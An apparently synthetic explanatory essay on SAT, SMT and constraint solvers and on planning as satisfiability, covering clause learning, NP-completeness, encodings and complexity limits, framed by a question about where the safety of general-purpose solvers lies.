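# SAT and constraint solvers: general-purpose search, narrow encodings and the question of where their safety lies

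## SAT solvers and the question they raise for AI safety

A SAT solver is a program that searches for a way to make a logical formula true by setting each of its variables to true or false. It either finds values that work or establishes that none exist. SAT is short for satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether such values exist (Fichte 2026, *Modern SAT Solving*, a university lecture). Engineers use SAT solvers to verify chips and operating systems, to work out which software packages can run side by side, and to draw up plans. Mathematicians have used them to settle open problems in combinatorics.

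A huge range of problems, including planning, can also be translated into SAT, and a machine that can plan its way to any goal is roughly what people who worry about AI fear. Yet almost nobody regards a SAT solver as dangerous. Either they are mistaken, or something about these programs or the way people use them makes them safe.

### A formula to solve by hand

Suppose that someone is arranging a meeting. Let *a* stand for "Anna comes", *b* for "Boris comes" and *c* for "Clara comes". The sign ∨ means "or", and ¬ means "not". There are four conditions:

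- a ∨ b (Anna or Boris comes, or both do)
- ¬a ∨ c (if Anna comes, so does Clara)
- ¬b ∨ c (if Boris comes, so does Clara)
- ¬a ∨ ¬c (Anna and Clara do not both come)

Each line is a clause, and the formula is true when all its clauses are true. Most solvers accept only formulas in this form. This is not much of a restriction, because a quick transformation converts any other formula to this form without changing whether a solution exists.

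Three variables allow 2³ = 8 assignments, few enough to write out on paper. Only one satisfies all four clauses, the one in which Anna stays away and Boris and Clara come. If we add a fifth clause, ¬b ∨ ¬c, which rules out Boris and Clara both coming, then no assignment works and the formula is unsatisfiable.

Checking every case is a correct way to solve SAT. The Russian word for this method is *perebor*, and Trakhtenbrot (1984) uses SAT as the first example of it in *A Survey of Russian Approaches to Perebor (Brute-Force Search) Algorithms*. The method goes through the combinations of truth values in some order and stops at the first that satisfies the formula. But *n* variables have 2ⁿ combinations, which is already about 10³⁰ for a hundred variables. Formulas from industry can have tens of thousands of variables, so a usable solver has to skip nearly all of the cases.

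### How a solver searches

The basic procedure comes from work by Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland around 1960. Two solvers, GRASP and Chaff, gave it its modern form around 2000. The meeting formula is enough to show the four moves.

The solver first guesses that *a* is true. Then it propagates the consequences. With *a* true, the second clause can be true only if *c* is true, so the solver sets *c* to true. But the fourth clause can now be true only if *c* is false. The solver learns from this conflict between the clauses ¬a ∨ c and ¬a ∨ ¬c. They contain *c* with opposite signs, so a logical rule called resolution removes *c* and leaves the new clause ¬a. This clause follows from the formula, so adding it loses no solutions. Finally, the solver backtracks by withdrawing its guess, and sets *a* to false as the new clause requires. Propagation then sets *b* to true by the first clause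 and *c* to true by the third.

The learned clause saves nothing in a formula this small. It would help if the same four clauses sat inside a larger formula and the solver had already guessed values for fifty unrelated variables before reaching *a*. Plain backtracking would undo the latest guess, carry on, and run into the same conflict again under other settings of those fifty variables. A modern solver that has learned ¬a would jump back past all fifty guesses at once and never try *a* as true again. This method is called conflict-driven clause learning. Much of the remaining speed comes from engineering: rules for picking the next variable (those in recent conflicts come first), restarts that drop every guess but keep the learned clauses, and regular deletion of learned clauses that seem unhelpful.

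Nothing in this loop refers to Anna or to meetings. In the standard input format, variables are whole numbers and a minus sign marks negation, so "Anna or Boris comes" reaches the solver as the line "1 2 0", where the zero ends the clause. The link between the numbers and the people is in the notes of whoever wrote the file. The formula that represents a real problem is called an encoding, and the term also covers the choice of what to represent. For example, the meeting formula has no variable for whether Boris's train is late. The encoder is the person or other program that writes the encoding.

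### Constraint solvers

Vardi (2014) describes SAT as a paradigmatic constraint-satisfaction problem. Here, "constraint solver" means a program that solves any problem of this kind, so the term includes SAT solvers.

Constraint programming lets a variable take more than two values. A variable might be the starting hour of a lecture, with values from 9 to 17, and a constraint might require five such variables to all differ. The solver propagates by crossing off values that can no longer occur. When it can't cross off any more, it guesses a value and backtracks if the guess fails.

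The other relative is SMT (satisfiability modulo theories), which adds statements about equality, numbers and other structured objects. Most SMT solvers contain a SAT solver. *LLM2SMT* (Janota and Olšák, 2026) describes the usual design. The program replaces each statement, such as x < y, with a true/false variable, and the SAT solver looks for an assignment that satisfies the resulting formula. A second component, the theory solver, then checks whether the statements made true by that assignment can all hold at once. If the SAT solver has made x < y, y < z and z < x all true, they cannot, and the theory solver returns a clause that forbids the combination. This repeats until an assignment passes the check or no satisfying assignment remains.

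Such a design can do badly on a problem that a person finds trivial. One standard set of test problems consists of a chain of choices: either x₁ = z₁ = x₂ or x₁ = v₁ = x₂, then the same for x₂ and x₃, and so on for *n* links, plus the condition that the first and last x differ. Either option makes neighbouring x's equal, so the first must equal the last and the problem has no solution. But the statement x₁ = x₂ appears nowhere in the formula, and the usual design cannot derive statements that are not already there, so it works through 2ⁿ combinations. Janota and Olšák removed the difficulty with a preprocessing step that looks for equalities common to both branches and adds them to the formula.

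The same work gives some idea of how open the technology is. A coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote all of its solver's code, partly from a published paper, and connected it to an existing SAT solver. On the standard benchmarks for one theory, equality, the result solved 7,468 problems, against 7,500 for z3 and 7,494 for cvc5, two mature SMT solvers. Early versions gave wrong answers, and finding the errors took systematic comparison with a reference solver.

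### NP, reduction and NP-completeness

The generality of SAT rests on a theorem from the early 1970s about the class NP. In Trakhtenbrot's definition, a problem belongs to NP if it asks, for an input *x*, whether some *y* has a property A(x, y), where *y* is not much longer than *x* and a program can test the property in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³. The function 2ⁿ eventually outgrows every such power. SAT fits this definition, with the formula as *x*, an assignment as *y*, and a test that checks the clauses one by one.

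A reduction from a problem R to a problem Q is a polynomial-time translation *f* such that the answer to *x* in R is yes exactly when the answer to *f(x)* in Q is yes. Anyone who can solve Q can then solve R by translating first. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every problem in NP reduces to it.

SAT was the first problem proved to be NP-complete. Cook (1971), in *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures*, started from an arbitrary problem in NP and a nondeterministic Turing machine for it. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and a nondeterministic one may have several allowed moves at each step. On a given input, the machine finishes within some number of steps T. Cook used separate variables to represent whether square *s* of the tape holds a certain symbol at step *t*, whether the machine is in a certain internal state at that step,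 and whether its head is over square *s*. Clauses then require that the head is over exactly one square at a time, that the first step matches the input, that each step follows from the previous one by the machine's rules, and that the machine accepts at some point. A satisfying assignment is a complete record of a successful run, so the formula is satisfiable exactly when such a run exists. The head cannot move beyond square T in T steps, so the number of variables is at most roughly a constant times T².

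Cook stated the theorem for tautologies, formulas that are true under every assignment. A test for tautologies also decides satisfiability, because a formula is satisfiable exactly when its negation is not a tautology.

*Universal Sequential Search Problems* (Levin, 1973) reached the result independently in the Soviet Union. It listed six "universal" problems, including one about logical formulas and one about filling a grid with numbers when only certain numbers may be neighbours. Levin also required reductions to provide quick procedures for turning a solution of either problem into a solution of the other, as well as matching yes-or-no answers. This version is more useful for planning, because knowing that a plan exists is little help without the plan itself.

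Neither paper proved that SAT is hard. Whether some method solves every formula in polynomial time is the P versus NP question, which is still open.

Cook's construction looks a lot like planning. If facts about a warehouse replace the tape squares and a forklift's moves replace the machine's rules, much the same kind of formula describes a plan of fixed length. AI researchers call this planning as satisfiability.

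### Tools and agents

If a solver can produce plans, it matters what happens to a plan afterwards. The best-known distinction between producing a plan and carrying it out comes from *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), a critique of an organisation that was then arguing that advanced AI could destroy humanity. One objection from Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was that the institute had overlooked a safer way to build AI.

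Karnofsky defines a tool and an agent as systems that both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, based on an existing data set D. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including what A is, what intermediate outcomes it would probably cause and which other actions score well, while the agent executes A. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the user free to change the settings or ignore the result. He also claims that in most or all modern software the calculating step can be separated from whatever follows it, so programmers can choose the tool version.

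The distinction has critics. In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong argues that with a superintelligent system, nearly the whole problem shifts to the summary. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents will be more capable and more valuable than tools.

A SAT solver is not an agent in Karnofsky's sense, because it executes nothing. It does not quite match his description of a tool either. It finds an assignment that satisfies a formula, so to maximise something the user has to call it repeatedly with a rising threshold or use an extended version. It also does not summarise anything, but outputs a list of signed numbers that a person or another program has to turn back into a plan. That other program could display the plan or send it straight to a forklift without any change to the solver.

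### The puzzle

The difficulty can now take the form of three premises.

1. A SAT solver can in principle solve any bounded planning problem.
2. A system that can solve any planning problem should worry us.
3. SAT solvers do not worry us.

"Bounded" in the first premise means that the problem has a finite list of facts and actions, a stated goal and a fixed number of time steps (the horizon) within which the plan must succeed. The second premise summarizes a familiar fear. In Karnofsky's account of the institute's position, a machine far more intelligent than people would reshape the world to suit its utility function (a numerical score of how good each outcome is), and people could not stop it. The third premise only describes an attitude. People have been calm about things that deserved alarm, so the puzzle has force only if the attitude is also justified.

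The premises appear inconsistent because the first two seem to imply that SAT solvers should worry us, but there are several possible gaps in that inference. The first premise covers only bounded problems, while the second covers planning problems without qualification. "Can in principle" leaves out running time, which can be long in practice. "System" might mean the solver alone, or the solver together with the people who write the formulas and act on the answers. Resolving the puzzle requires determining which of these gaps is real and how much safety it provides.

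There are four places where the safety could lie, and it may lie in more than one of them.

- It could lie in the solver. Perhaps a search of this kind is harmless whatever formula it receives, in which case a much stronger solver would be harmless too.
- It could lie in the encoding and its author. The solver works only with the variables, actions, horizon and goal that someone has written down, and on this account a different encoder could make the same solver dangerous.
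- It could lie in limited speed. The formulas that would describe a dangerous plan may simply be too hard to solve in any reasonable time, and the protection would then last only as long as the difficulty does.
- It could lie with the people who check and use the answer, who can reject a plan before anything happens, provided that they understand what they are looking at.

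## How a planning problem is turned into a formula

A planner is a program that takes a starting situation, a list of possible actions and a goal, and looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. In 1992 the AI researchers Henry Kautz and Bart Selman proposed using a SAT solver to find this sequence. One program translates the planning problem into a formula, the solver looks for an assignment that satisfies it, and the first program translates that assignment into a plan.

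This went against the usual practice. Around 1970, researchers had tried to plan by proving theorems in first-order logic, a richer logic that allows statements about "all" and "some" objects, but their programs failed on problems of realistic size. Most later planners followed STRIPS, a 1971 system, and used special-purpose methods to search through possible situations or partial plans. Kautz and Selman (1996) argued in *Pushing the Envelope* that the field had drawn the wrong lesson from the early failures. They thought first-order theorem proving scaled badly, but that general-purpose reasoning could still work because SAT solvers had become much faster.

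In Kautz and Selman's experiments, the specialised planner Graphplan needed more than seven hours to solve a problem about restacking blocks, while a SAT solver called Walksat needed 22 seconds. On a delivery problem with trucks and aeroplanes, Graphplan found no plan in ten hours, and Walksat found one with 65 actions in 1.9 seconds. But Kautz and Selman had written the formulas for these Walksat runs by hand, using their own understanding of blocks and trucks, so it was unclear how much of the speedup came from the solver.

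### A robot and a parcel

A small example shows the whole translation. A robot and a parcel are in room A, and the parcel should end up in room B. Five facts describe any situation: robotA and robotB (the robot is in that room), parcelA and parcelB (the parcel is on the floor of that room), and held (the robot is holding the parcel). There are six actions.

| Action | True beforehand | Becomes true | Becomes false |
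|---|---|---|---|
| goAB | robotA | robotB | robotA |
| goBA | robotB | robotA | robotB |
| pickA | robotA, parcelA | held | parcelA |
| pickB | robotB, parcelB | held | parcelB |
| putA | robotA, held | parcelA | held |
| putB | robotB, held | parcelB | held |

Planners call the entries in the second column preconditions and those in the last two columns effects.

Each fact gets a separate variable for every time point, as in Cook's construction, and each action gets one for every step. With a horizon of *n* steps there are *n* + 1 time points, numbered from 0, and step *t* leads from time point *t* − 1 to time point *t*. That makes 5(*n* + 1) + 6*n* variables, or 38 at horizon 3. For example, held@2 means "the robot is holding the parcel at time point 2", and goAB@2 means "the robot goes from A to B in step 2".

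The formula needs six kinds of clause. Here is one of each, for horizon 3:

- Initial state: ¬parcelB@0 (the parcel does not start in room B)
- Goal: parcelB@3 (it is there at the end)
- Precondition: ¬putB@3 ∨ held@2 (if the robot puts the parcel down in B in step 3, it was holding it just before)
- Effect: ¬putB@3 ∨ parcelB@3 (if it does so, the parcel is in B afterwards)
- At most one action per step: ¬pickA@1 ∨ ¬goAB@1 (the robot does not pick up the parcel and leave in the same step)
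- Frame axiom: parcelB@2 ∨ ¬parcelB@3 ∨ putB@3 (if the parcel was not in B at time point 2 but is there at time point 3, the robot put it down there in step 3)

Without the last clause, the parcel could simply appear in room B. A person takes it for granted that parcels stay where they are, but the solver has only the clauses. A frame axiom in this form is called explanatory because it lists the actions that could explain a change. Each fact needs two of these axioms per step, one for becoming true and one for becoming false.

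The complete formula at horizon 3 has 147 clauses. Five give the initial state and one gives the goal. Each step contributes 10 clauses for preconditions, 12 for effects, 15 that forbid pairs of actions, and 10 frame axioms. These 47 clauses are the same at every step except for the time numbers, so a compiler can write them once and copy them.

### Trying one horizon after another

The planner is not given the length of the shortest plan, which is three steps, so it builds the formula for horizon 1, runs the solver on it, and moves on to horizon 2 if the answer is "unsatisfiable".

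At horizon 1, propagation alone shows that the formula is unsatisfiable. The parcel must be in B at time point 1 and is not there at time point 0, so by the frame axiom putB@1 must be true. Its precondition is held@0, which the initial state makes false.

Horizon 2 also fails. The robot still cannot put the parcel down in B in step 1, so it must do so in step 2, which means that at time point 1 it must be in room B and holding the parcel. Being in B at that point requires goAB@1, and holding the parcel requires pickA@1, but the clause ¬pickA@1 ∨ ¬goAB@1 forbids doing both in one step.

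At horizon 3 the solver has to guess. Suppose it guesses that putB@2 is true. It runs into the conflict from horizon 2 and learns the clause ¬putB@2. Propagation now makes putB@3 true, and with it held@2 and robotB@2. If the solver next guesses goAB@2, everything else follows by propagation:

| | Time 0 | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robotA | true | true | false | false |
| robotB | false | false | true | true |
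| parcelA | true | false | false | false |
| parcelB | false | false | false | true |
| held | false | true | true | false |

Of the 18 action variables, only pickA@1, goAB@2 and putB@3 are true. In time order, they give the plan: pick up the parcel, go to room B, put it down. The formula has 2³⁸ (about 275 billion) possible assignments, and this is the only one that satisfies it.

Much of this reasoning ran backwards from the goal, although nobody programmed the solver to work that way. Kautz and Selman point out that their solvers had no information about which variables stood for goals and which for actions. They consider this an advantage, because consequences can spread from any part of the formula, whereas most planners search strictly forwards or strictly backwards.

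Rintanen (2021), in *Planning and SAT*, gives the general form of the guarantee behind the method. Let T(t) be the block of constraints for one step, with exactly one action allowed. The formula

initial state ∧ T(0) ∧ T(1) ∧ … ∧ T(n − 1) ∧ goal at time n

The formula (∧ means "and") is satisfiable exactly when some sequence of *n* actions leads from the initial state to the goal. The parcel encoding allows at most one action per step, so the robot may stand idle, and a plan that fits into three steps also fits into four.

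If the planner tries the horizons in order, the first plan it finds is also the shortest. But if there is no plan, the loop never ends, and if the shortest plan is extremely long, the formula may become too large to build. Kautz and Selman suggest that it is quicker to double the horizon until a plan appears and then narrow it down. If the shortest plan has seven steps, the planner tries horizons of 2, 4, 8, 6 and 7.

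The solver usually spends the most time on the last few horizons before the first one that has a plan, because rejecting a horizon means ruling out every assignment, whereas finding a plan takes only one that works. In four of the six problems that Rintanen plots, the solving time rises steeply up to the last unsatisfiable formula and then falls sharply. If a plan that is longer than necessary is acceptable, the planner can avoid much of this time by working on several horizons at once. In one scheme, each horizon gets a fixed fraction of the processor time that the previous one gets. With a fraction of 0.8, this is never more than five times slower than trying the horizons in order, and there is no limit to how much faster it can be.

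Finding a plan of a given length and proving that none exists may call for different solvers. Walksat starts from a random assignment and repeatedly flips a variable in some clause that is still false. It often finds solutions quickly, but it cannot prove that none exists. On Kautz and Selman's hardest problem, which had 19 blocks, Walksat found a plan with 36 operations in about 16 minutes. A systematic solver called Tableau proved that 34 operations were not enough, but it could not find the 36-operation plan.

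### The same problem in different formulas

The original 1992 encoding would have given a different formula for the parcel problem. It used classical frame axioms, which list what each action leaves unchanged. One such axiom is ¬goAB@2 ∨ ¬parcelB@1 ∨ parcelB@2, which means that if the parcel is in B and the robot goes from A to B, the parcel stays in B. Each action in the example leaves three facts unchanged, and each of these facts needs one clause for staying true and one for staying false. This gives 36 clauses per step, compared with 10 explanatory ones. Classical axioms also need a clause requiring some action at every step, because they don't stop facts from changing when no action occurs.

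Ernst, Millstein and Weld (1997), in *Automatic SAT-Compilation of Planning Problems*, tested how much such choices matter. They wrote a compiler that takes a planning problem in the STRIPS notation (facts, actions, preconditions and effects, as in the table above) and produces any of eight encodings. It combines the two kinds of frame axiom with four ways of representing actions. Take an action that moves one object from a second object to a third, in a world with 20 objects:

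- The regular representation has one variable for every complete action, such as "move block 3 from block 5 to the table". This makes 20³ = 8,000 variables per step.
- Simple splitting has separate variables for the thing moved, the source and the destination, 60 in total.
- Overloaded splitting lets different kinds of action share these variables and adds one variable per kind.
- The bitwise representation numbers the actions and stores the number in binary, which takes 13 variables.

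The bitwise version came out worst, though one might expect it to win. The regular representation with explanatory frame axioms produced one of the two smallest formulas and was also fast to solve. The difference arises in a clean-up stage between compiler and solver, which removes variables whose values are already determined. This stage removes many variables when each stands for one definite action, but few when each is a binary digit shared by thousands of actions, so the bitwise formulas ended up with more variables than the others. The explanatory axioms did well because most actions change only a few facts.

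Ernst and colleagues also measured how much the earlier results depended on knowledge that Kautz and Selman had added by hand. The handwritten blocks formulas contained statements such as "only one block can be on another" and "the table is never on anything". On the largest of three problems, Walksat took about 380 seconds with these statements and had not finished after 7,000 seconds without them. The formula with the statements had more than twice as many clauses (50,457 against 22,535), but the extra clauses sped up the search by exposing hopeless assignments early.

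Later compilers automated part of this work. In *Unifying SAT-based and Graph-based Planning*, Kautz and Selman presented Blackbox, a planner that translates STRIPS problems into SAT using Graphplan's internal data structure, which records many pairs of facts and actions that cannot occur together. Rintanen, Heljanko and Niemelä (2006), in *Planning as satisfiability*, compared Blackbox with their own encoding, which allows the same plans. On one blocks problem, the Blackbox formula had 11.1 million clauses while theirs had 0.7 million, and the solver took 24 seconds rather than one. On one delivery problem, the Blackbox formula was three times as large but took a third of the time to solve, so a formula's length is a poor guide to its difficulty.

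### Several actions in one step

The biggest gains in speed came from relaxing the rule of one action per step. If two robots in different rooms each pick up a parcel, the order makes no difference, so a solver that considers both orders wastes effort. Graphplan already allowed actions to share a step if they could happen in any order with the same result. Rintanen and colleagues call this the ∀-step rule, after the logical sign for "all". Their alternative, the ∃-step rule (after the sign for "some"), allows actions to share a step if at least one order works.

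The parcel problem shows the difference. The robot can pick up the parcel and then leave room A, but it can't do the two in the opposite order, since it must be in A to pick the parcel up. The ∀-step rule requires actions in the same step to work in every order, so it keeps the clause ¬pickA@1 ∨ ¬goAB@1, and the shortest horizon is still 3. The ∃-step rule requires only one order that works, so it drops the clause, and the formula becomes satisfiable at horizon 2, with pickA and goAB in step 1 and putB in step 2. The planner then puts pickA before goAB, so the robot performs the same actions in the same order as before.

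On a larger problem, a delivery task from a planning competition, the ∃-step rule reduced the horizon from 13 to 8 and the solving time at that horizon from 1.35 seconds to 0.03. The plans averaged roughly 123 actions with or without the rule. Rintanen and colleagues report that the ∃-step encoding was often one or two orders of magnitude faster across the competition problems.

None of these steps has a length in minutes. If it matters that driving takes an hour and loading ten minutes, the planner can use an SMT solver instead. In the version Rintanen describes, each step has a numerical clock time, and an action that takes time *d* takes effect at a later step whose clock time is exactly *d* greater.

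### Comparison with heuristic search

The main competitor is heuristic search, which uses neither a horizon nor a formula. A planner of this type starts from the initial state, works out which states its actions lead to, and estimates how far each one is from the goal. It then continues from the states that look most promising.

Kautz writes in *Deconstructing Planning as Satisfiability* that a few years after SAT-based planning's success in 1996, heuristic search appeared vastly superior, and many researchers dismissed the earlier results as a fluke. Then the SAT-based planner Satplan surprisingly won first place in a planning competition. Most planners today nevertheless use heuristic search, according to *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025).

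SAT-based planners do best on certain kinds of problem, including those with too many possible actions to list. Problem descriptions usually contain general action schemas, such as "vehicle *v* drives from *x* to *y*", and most planners begin by grounding them, which means replacing the variables with every combination of objects. With 100 vehicles and 100 locations, the driving schema alone produces 990,000 actions, and schemas with more variables produce even more.

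*Encoding Lifted Classical Planning in Propositional Logic* (Höller and Behnke, 2022) describes LiSAT, a planner that avoids grounding altogether. LiSAT has variables for which schema is used at each step and which objects fill its places, but none for the facts that hold between steps. Instead, its clauses require that an earlier action or the initial state made each precondition true and that no action since then has made it false. Compared with heuristic planners that also avoid grounding in advance, LiSAT had a slightly higher score for problems solved when any plan would do, and a score three times as high when the plan had to be the shortest possible.

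This pattern fits the horizon loop, which finds a shortest plan first anyway. A heuristic planner can stop much earlier if its plan does not have to be the shortest.

LiSAT has to relate each step to all earlier ones, so its formula grows with the square of the plan's length. Filipe and Behnke (2026), in *When both Grounding and not Grounding are Bad*, bring back variables for the facts at each time point, but ground them only partly. For example, a package is only in one place at a time, so a few variables for "where package 1 is" can replace a long list of separate facts. The formula then grows in proportion to the plan's length, and the new encodings beat LiSAT in five of nine test domains. A version that grounded all the facts was not competitive.

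SAT also does well in hierarchical planning, where the problem description includes methods for breaking large tasks into smaller ones. On the hierarchical problems from the 2020 and 2023 planning competitions, the SAT-based planner *SibylSat* (2024) solved more than the planners it was compared with and had the best competition score in 19 domains.

These results show that the first premise of the puzzle holds for working software as well as in theory, though they do not make SAT the best general method of planning.

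### What the compiler decides and what the author has decided

In planning, the encoder is a person together with a compiler. The person describes the problem, now usually in a standard language, PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), and the compiler turns the description into clauses. In the parcel example, they divide the work as follows.

| Decision | In the example | Made by |
|---|---|---|
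| Which objects and facts exist | one robot, one parcel, two rooms; five facts | author |
| What the actions require and change | going, picking up, putting down | author |
| Where things start and what counts as success | both in A; parcel in B | author |
| Which concrete actions to create | six | compiler |
| How to state that facts persist | explanatory frame axioms | compiler |
| Whether actions may share a step | no | compiler |
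| Which implied clauses to add | none | compiler |
| Which horizons to try, and in what order | 1, 2, 3 | planner's control program |

The compiler does more than the table shows. Rintanen and colleagues' compiler first removes actions that can never take place. In some delivery problems, for example, the description includes drives between places in any city for every truck, but a truck can never leave the city it starts in, so the compiler can remove its drives in all other cities. The compiler then looks for invariants, pairs of facts that are never both true in any situation the actions can produce, and adds a clause for each. In the parcel problem it could add ¬robotA@t ∨ ¬robotB@t for every time point. None of the 147 clauses directly prevents the robot from being in both rooms at once. This restriction follows from the initial state and the effects of the actions, but with an explicit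 clause the solver doesn't have to derive it.

These choices can change the solving time by orders of magnitude, but if the compiler is correct, which sequences of actions count as plans depends only on the description. For example, suppose someone edited the description so that putting the parcel down in B also required an open door. If the door started closed and no action opened it, every correct compiler would produce an unsatisfiable formula at every horizon.

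By this test, the handwritten statements about blocks in 1996 belong with the compiler's work, because they were already true in every situation the actions could produce and so ruled out no plans. Other handwritten clauses do rule out plans. Kautz and Selman mention that it is easy to add constraints on intermediate situations or on the plan itself, such as requiring the robot to stack each block immediately after picking it up. Similarly, one short clause per time point could rule out any plan in which a delivery robot enters a certain room.

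The control program is a less clear case. The order in which it tries the horizons affects the solving time and perhaps the length of the plan, but an upper limit on the horizon excludes any plan that needs more time points. In one set of experiments, Rintanen and colleagues stopped at 60 time points and three minutes per formula. They note that some of the unsolved problems may have had solutions.

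No compiler in these experiments adds facts about the world that the author left out. If the parcel is fragile but that fact is not in the description, none of the eight 1997 encodings would contain a variable for whether it breaks.

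## What NP-completeness makes universal and what it does not

The first premise of the puzzle was that a SAT solver can in principle solve any bounded planning problem. It sounds alarming because it makes the solver universal, and "universal" was also Levin's word for the problems now called NP-complete. But people can mean three different things when they call a SAT solver universal:

- Translation: every problem in NP has an efficient translation into SAT.
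- Speed: a solver can solve the translated problem in a reasonable time.
- Knowledge: the solver knows something about every subject those problems concern.

Only the claim about translation is a theorem. The claim about speed holds for many problems but not all, and the claim about knowledge is false. These limits matter because a program that was universal in all three senses would be close to the machine that people fear.

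### Plans too long to write out

The theorem does not cover all of planning. It applies only to problems in NP, whose solutions must be short enough to check quickly, and some planning problems with short descriptions have only very long solutions.

The standard example is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of discs of different sizes sits on one of three pegs. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Before moving the largest disc, the player must move all the others to the spare peg, and afterwards must move them back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one. The shortest solution for *n* discs has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for 10 discs and 1,073,741,823 for 30.

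In a planning formula with one action per step, each of these moves needs its own copy of the variables. Recording which of the three pegs each of the 30 discs is on takes 90 variables, so the formula would need about 97 billion variables for the disc positions alone. A person can give the solution in a sentence: move everything except the largest disc to the spare peg, move the largest disc, move the rest on top of it, and move the smaller stacks in the same way. The formula cannot express this procedure, because its variables stand for individual moves.

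Bylander (1994) showed in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a plan exists, with no limit on its length, is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in it. The class contains NP, and most researchers believe it is larger, though nobody has proved this. If they are right, no polynomial-time translation can turn every planning problem into a SAT formula.

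One half of the proof shows that planning needs little memory. With *n* facts there are at most 2ⁿ situations, so a plan with 2ⁿ or more steps must visit some situation twice, and the steps between the two visits can be cut. A program can check whether at most N steps lead from one situation to another by trying every possible halfway situation and checking each half the same way, with N/2 steps. It stores only one halfway situation for each level of halving, and 2ⁿ steps allow only *n* levels. The program may still take an extremely long time to run.

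The other half shows that planning is as hard as anything in PSPACE. Like Cook, Bylander simulates a Turing machine, but he turns the machine's moves into actions and uses facts to describe only the current state of the tape. Cook's formula has variables for every square at every step, so it grows with the length of the run, whereas Bylander's planning problem grows only with the amount of tape, and the run can be exponentially longer. His actions, like those of the parcel robot, need at most two preconditions and two effects each.

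Stating a limit on the number of steps is not enough to bring planning back into NP. Bylander also considers whether a plan with at most *k* steps exists, where *k* is a number in the input, and this problem is PSPACE-complete too. A large number takes only a few digits to write, so *k* can be as high as 2ⁿ, which is too high to have any effect. "Bounded" in the first premise must therefore mean that the steps are few enough to write out one by one.

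Some domains guarantee short plans. If no action ever makes a fact false, every useful action adds at least one new fact, so the shortest plan has no more steps than there are facts. Planning of this kind is NP-complete. For some other restricted forms of planning, it is not known whether the problem is in NP. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) covers one of these, in which each action has one precondition and one effect. Problems of this form are at least as hard as SAT. The study included running a SAT solver on small instances.

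Richer planning languages are harder still. According to Giménez and Jonsson (2008), deciding whether a plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete for problems in PDDL, which means it can take an exponential amount of memory. They add that planning problems usually have structure that makes them much easier. *New Complexity Results for Classical Planning Benchmarks* reports that in many test domains, deciding whether any plan exists takes only polynomial time, but deciding whether one exists within a given length is NP-complete. When stacking blocks, for example, a planner can always put every block on the table and then build the required stacks. A SAT-based planner that has to find the shortest plan may therefore be solving a harder problem than the one its user posed.

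The limit on plan length does little to explain why nobody fears SAT solvers, because few people could carry out a plan with a billion steps, and most plans that anyone would want or fear are much shorter.

### Opponents and uncertainty

The parcel robot knows where everything is, its actions always work, and nobody interferes. If an opponent could act after each of the robot's moves, the robot would need a strategy with a reply to everything the opponent might do. If the opponent had ten options in each of 20 rounds, the strategy would have to cover 10²⁰ sequences of moves, far too many to write down and check.

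The question has also changed form. It is now whether there is a first action such that, for every reply, there is a second action, and so on until the goal is reached. SAT is limited to whether some assignment works. Adding "for every" to SAT gives quantified Boolean formulas, but deciding those is PSPACE-complete.

Uncertainty causes similar trouble. If the parcel could start in either of two rooms, the robot needs a plan that works for both. The encoder can write a copy of the formula for each case and require the same actions in both copies. With 50 unknown facts, there could be 2⁵⁰ cases, about a thousand trillion.

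This restriction matters more to the puzzle than the one on length, because any plan that other people would resist is a game against them. An encoder can get around it by assuming how the opponents will behave. The solver may then find a plan, but its reliability will depend on that assumption.

With these limits, the first premise is only that a SAT solver can in principle solve any planning problem that someone has encoded with a known starting situation, predictable actions and few enough steps to write out.

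### From a translation to an answer

A polynomial translation can still produce a formula that is too large to use. Kautz, McAllester and Selman suggested in *Encoding Plans in Propositional Logic* that growth with the cube of a problem's size might be acceptable, while growth with the fourth power might be too much for the solvers of the time. For a problem of size 100, the cube is a million and the fourth power is a hundred million.

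They warned especially about actions that involve three or more objects. With 20 objects there are 8,000 possible moves, and forbidding every pair of them from sharing a step takes about 32 million clauses per step, compared with 15 for the parcel robot. Simple splitting reduces this to 570 clauses. At the time, the systematic solver Tableau reached its limit at 2,800 variables and six hours, and Walksat could handle about 10,000 variables.

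Solvers now handle much larger formulas, but no known method is fast on all of them, and many researchers suspect that none exists. Backstrom and Jonsson describe the Exponential Time Hypothesis as the conjecture that no algorithm solves *k*-SAT, the version of SAT with at most *k* variables in each clause, in subexponential time. The conjecture applies when *k* is three or more, since formulas with at most two variables per clause are easy to solve. If it is true, the time needed for the hardest formulas grows exponentially with the number of variables, whatever the solver.

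Faster machines help little when running time grows exponentially. Schreiber, Niemetz and Preiner (2026) report that some of the best parallel and distributed solvers are hundreds of times faster than the best sequential ones on difficult problems. If each additional variable doubled the running time, a solver 500 times as fast could handle only about nine more variables in the same time.

Most formulas from engineering are much easier than the worst case. Many of their variables depend on a few others, so a single guess can settle thousands of values by propagation, and a learned clause can rule out a large part of the search. But it is hard to predict whether a particular formula will be easy. Subercaseaux (2026), in a thesis proposal on SAT encodings, writes that designing encodings, which strongly affect speed, is still more of an art than a science.

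### Two uses at scale

Amazon's cloud business runs SAT and SMT solvers more than a billion times a day, according to Whalen's *SAT and SMT Solving at Cloud Scale*. Many of these runs check access policies, the rules that determine who may read a customer's data. One rule might admit anyone from a certain network, while another excludes part of that network unless the request comes from a certain company. With many such rules, a person can easily miss a combination that lets strangers in. The solver receives a formula that is satisfiable exactly when some request from a stranger would get through. If the formula is unsatisfiable, strangers cannot read the data, provided the formula represents the policy correctly. Most of these queries take seconds or less, but Whalen says Amazon also has large queries about code and hardware that are at the limit of what solvers can do.

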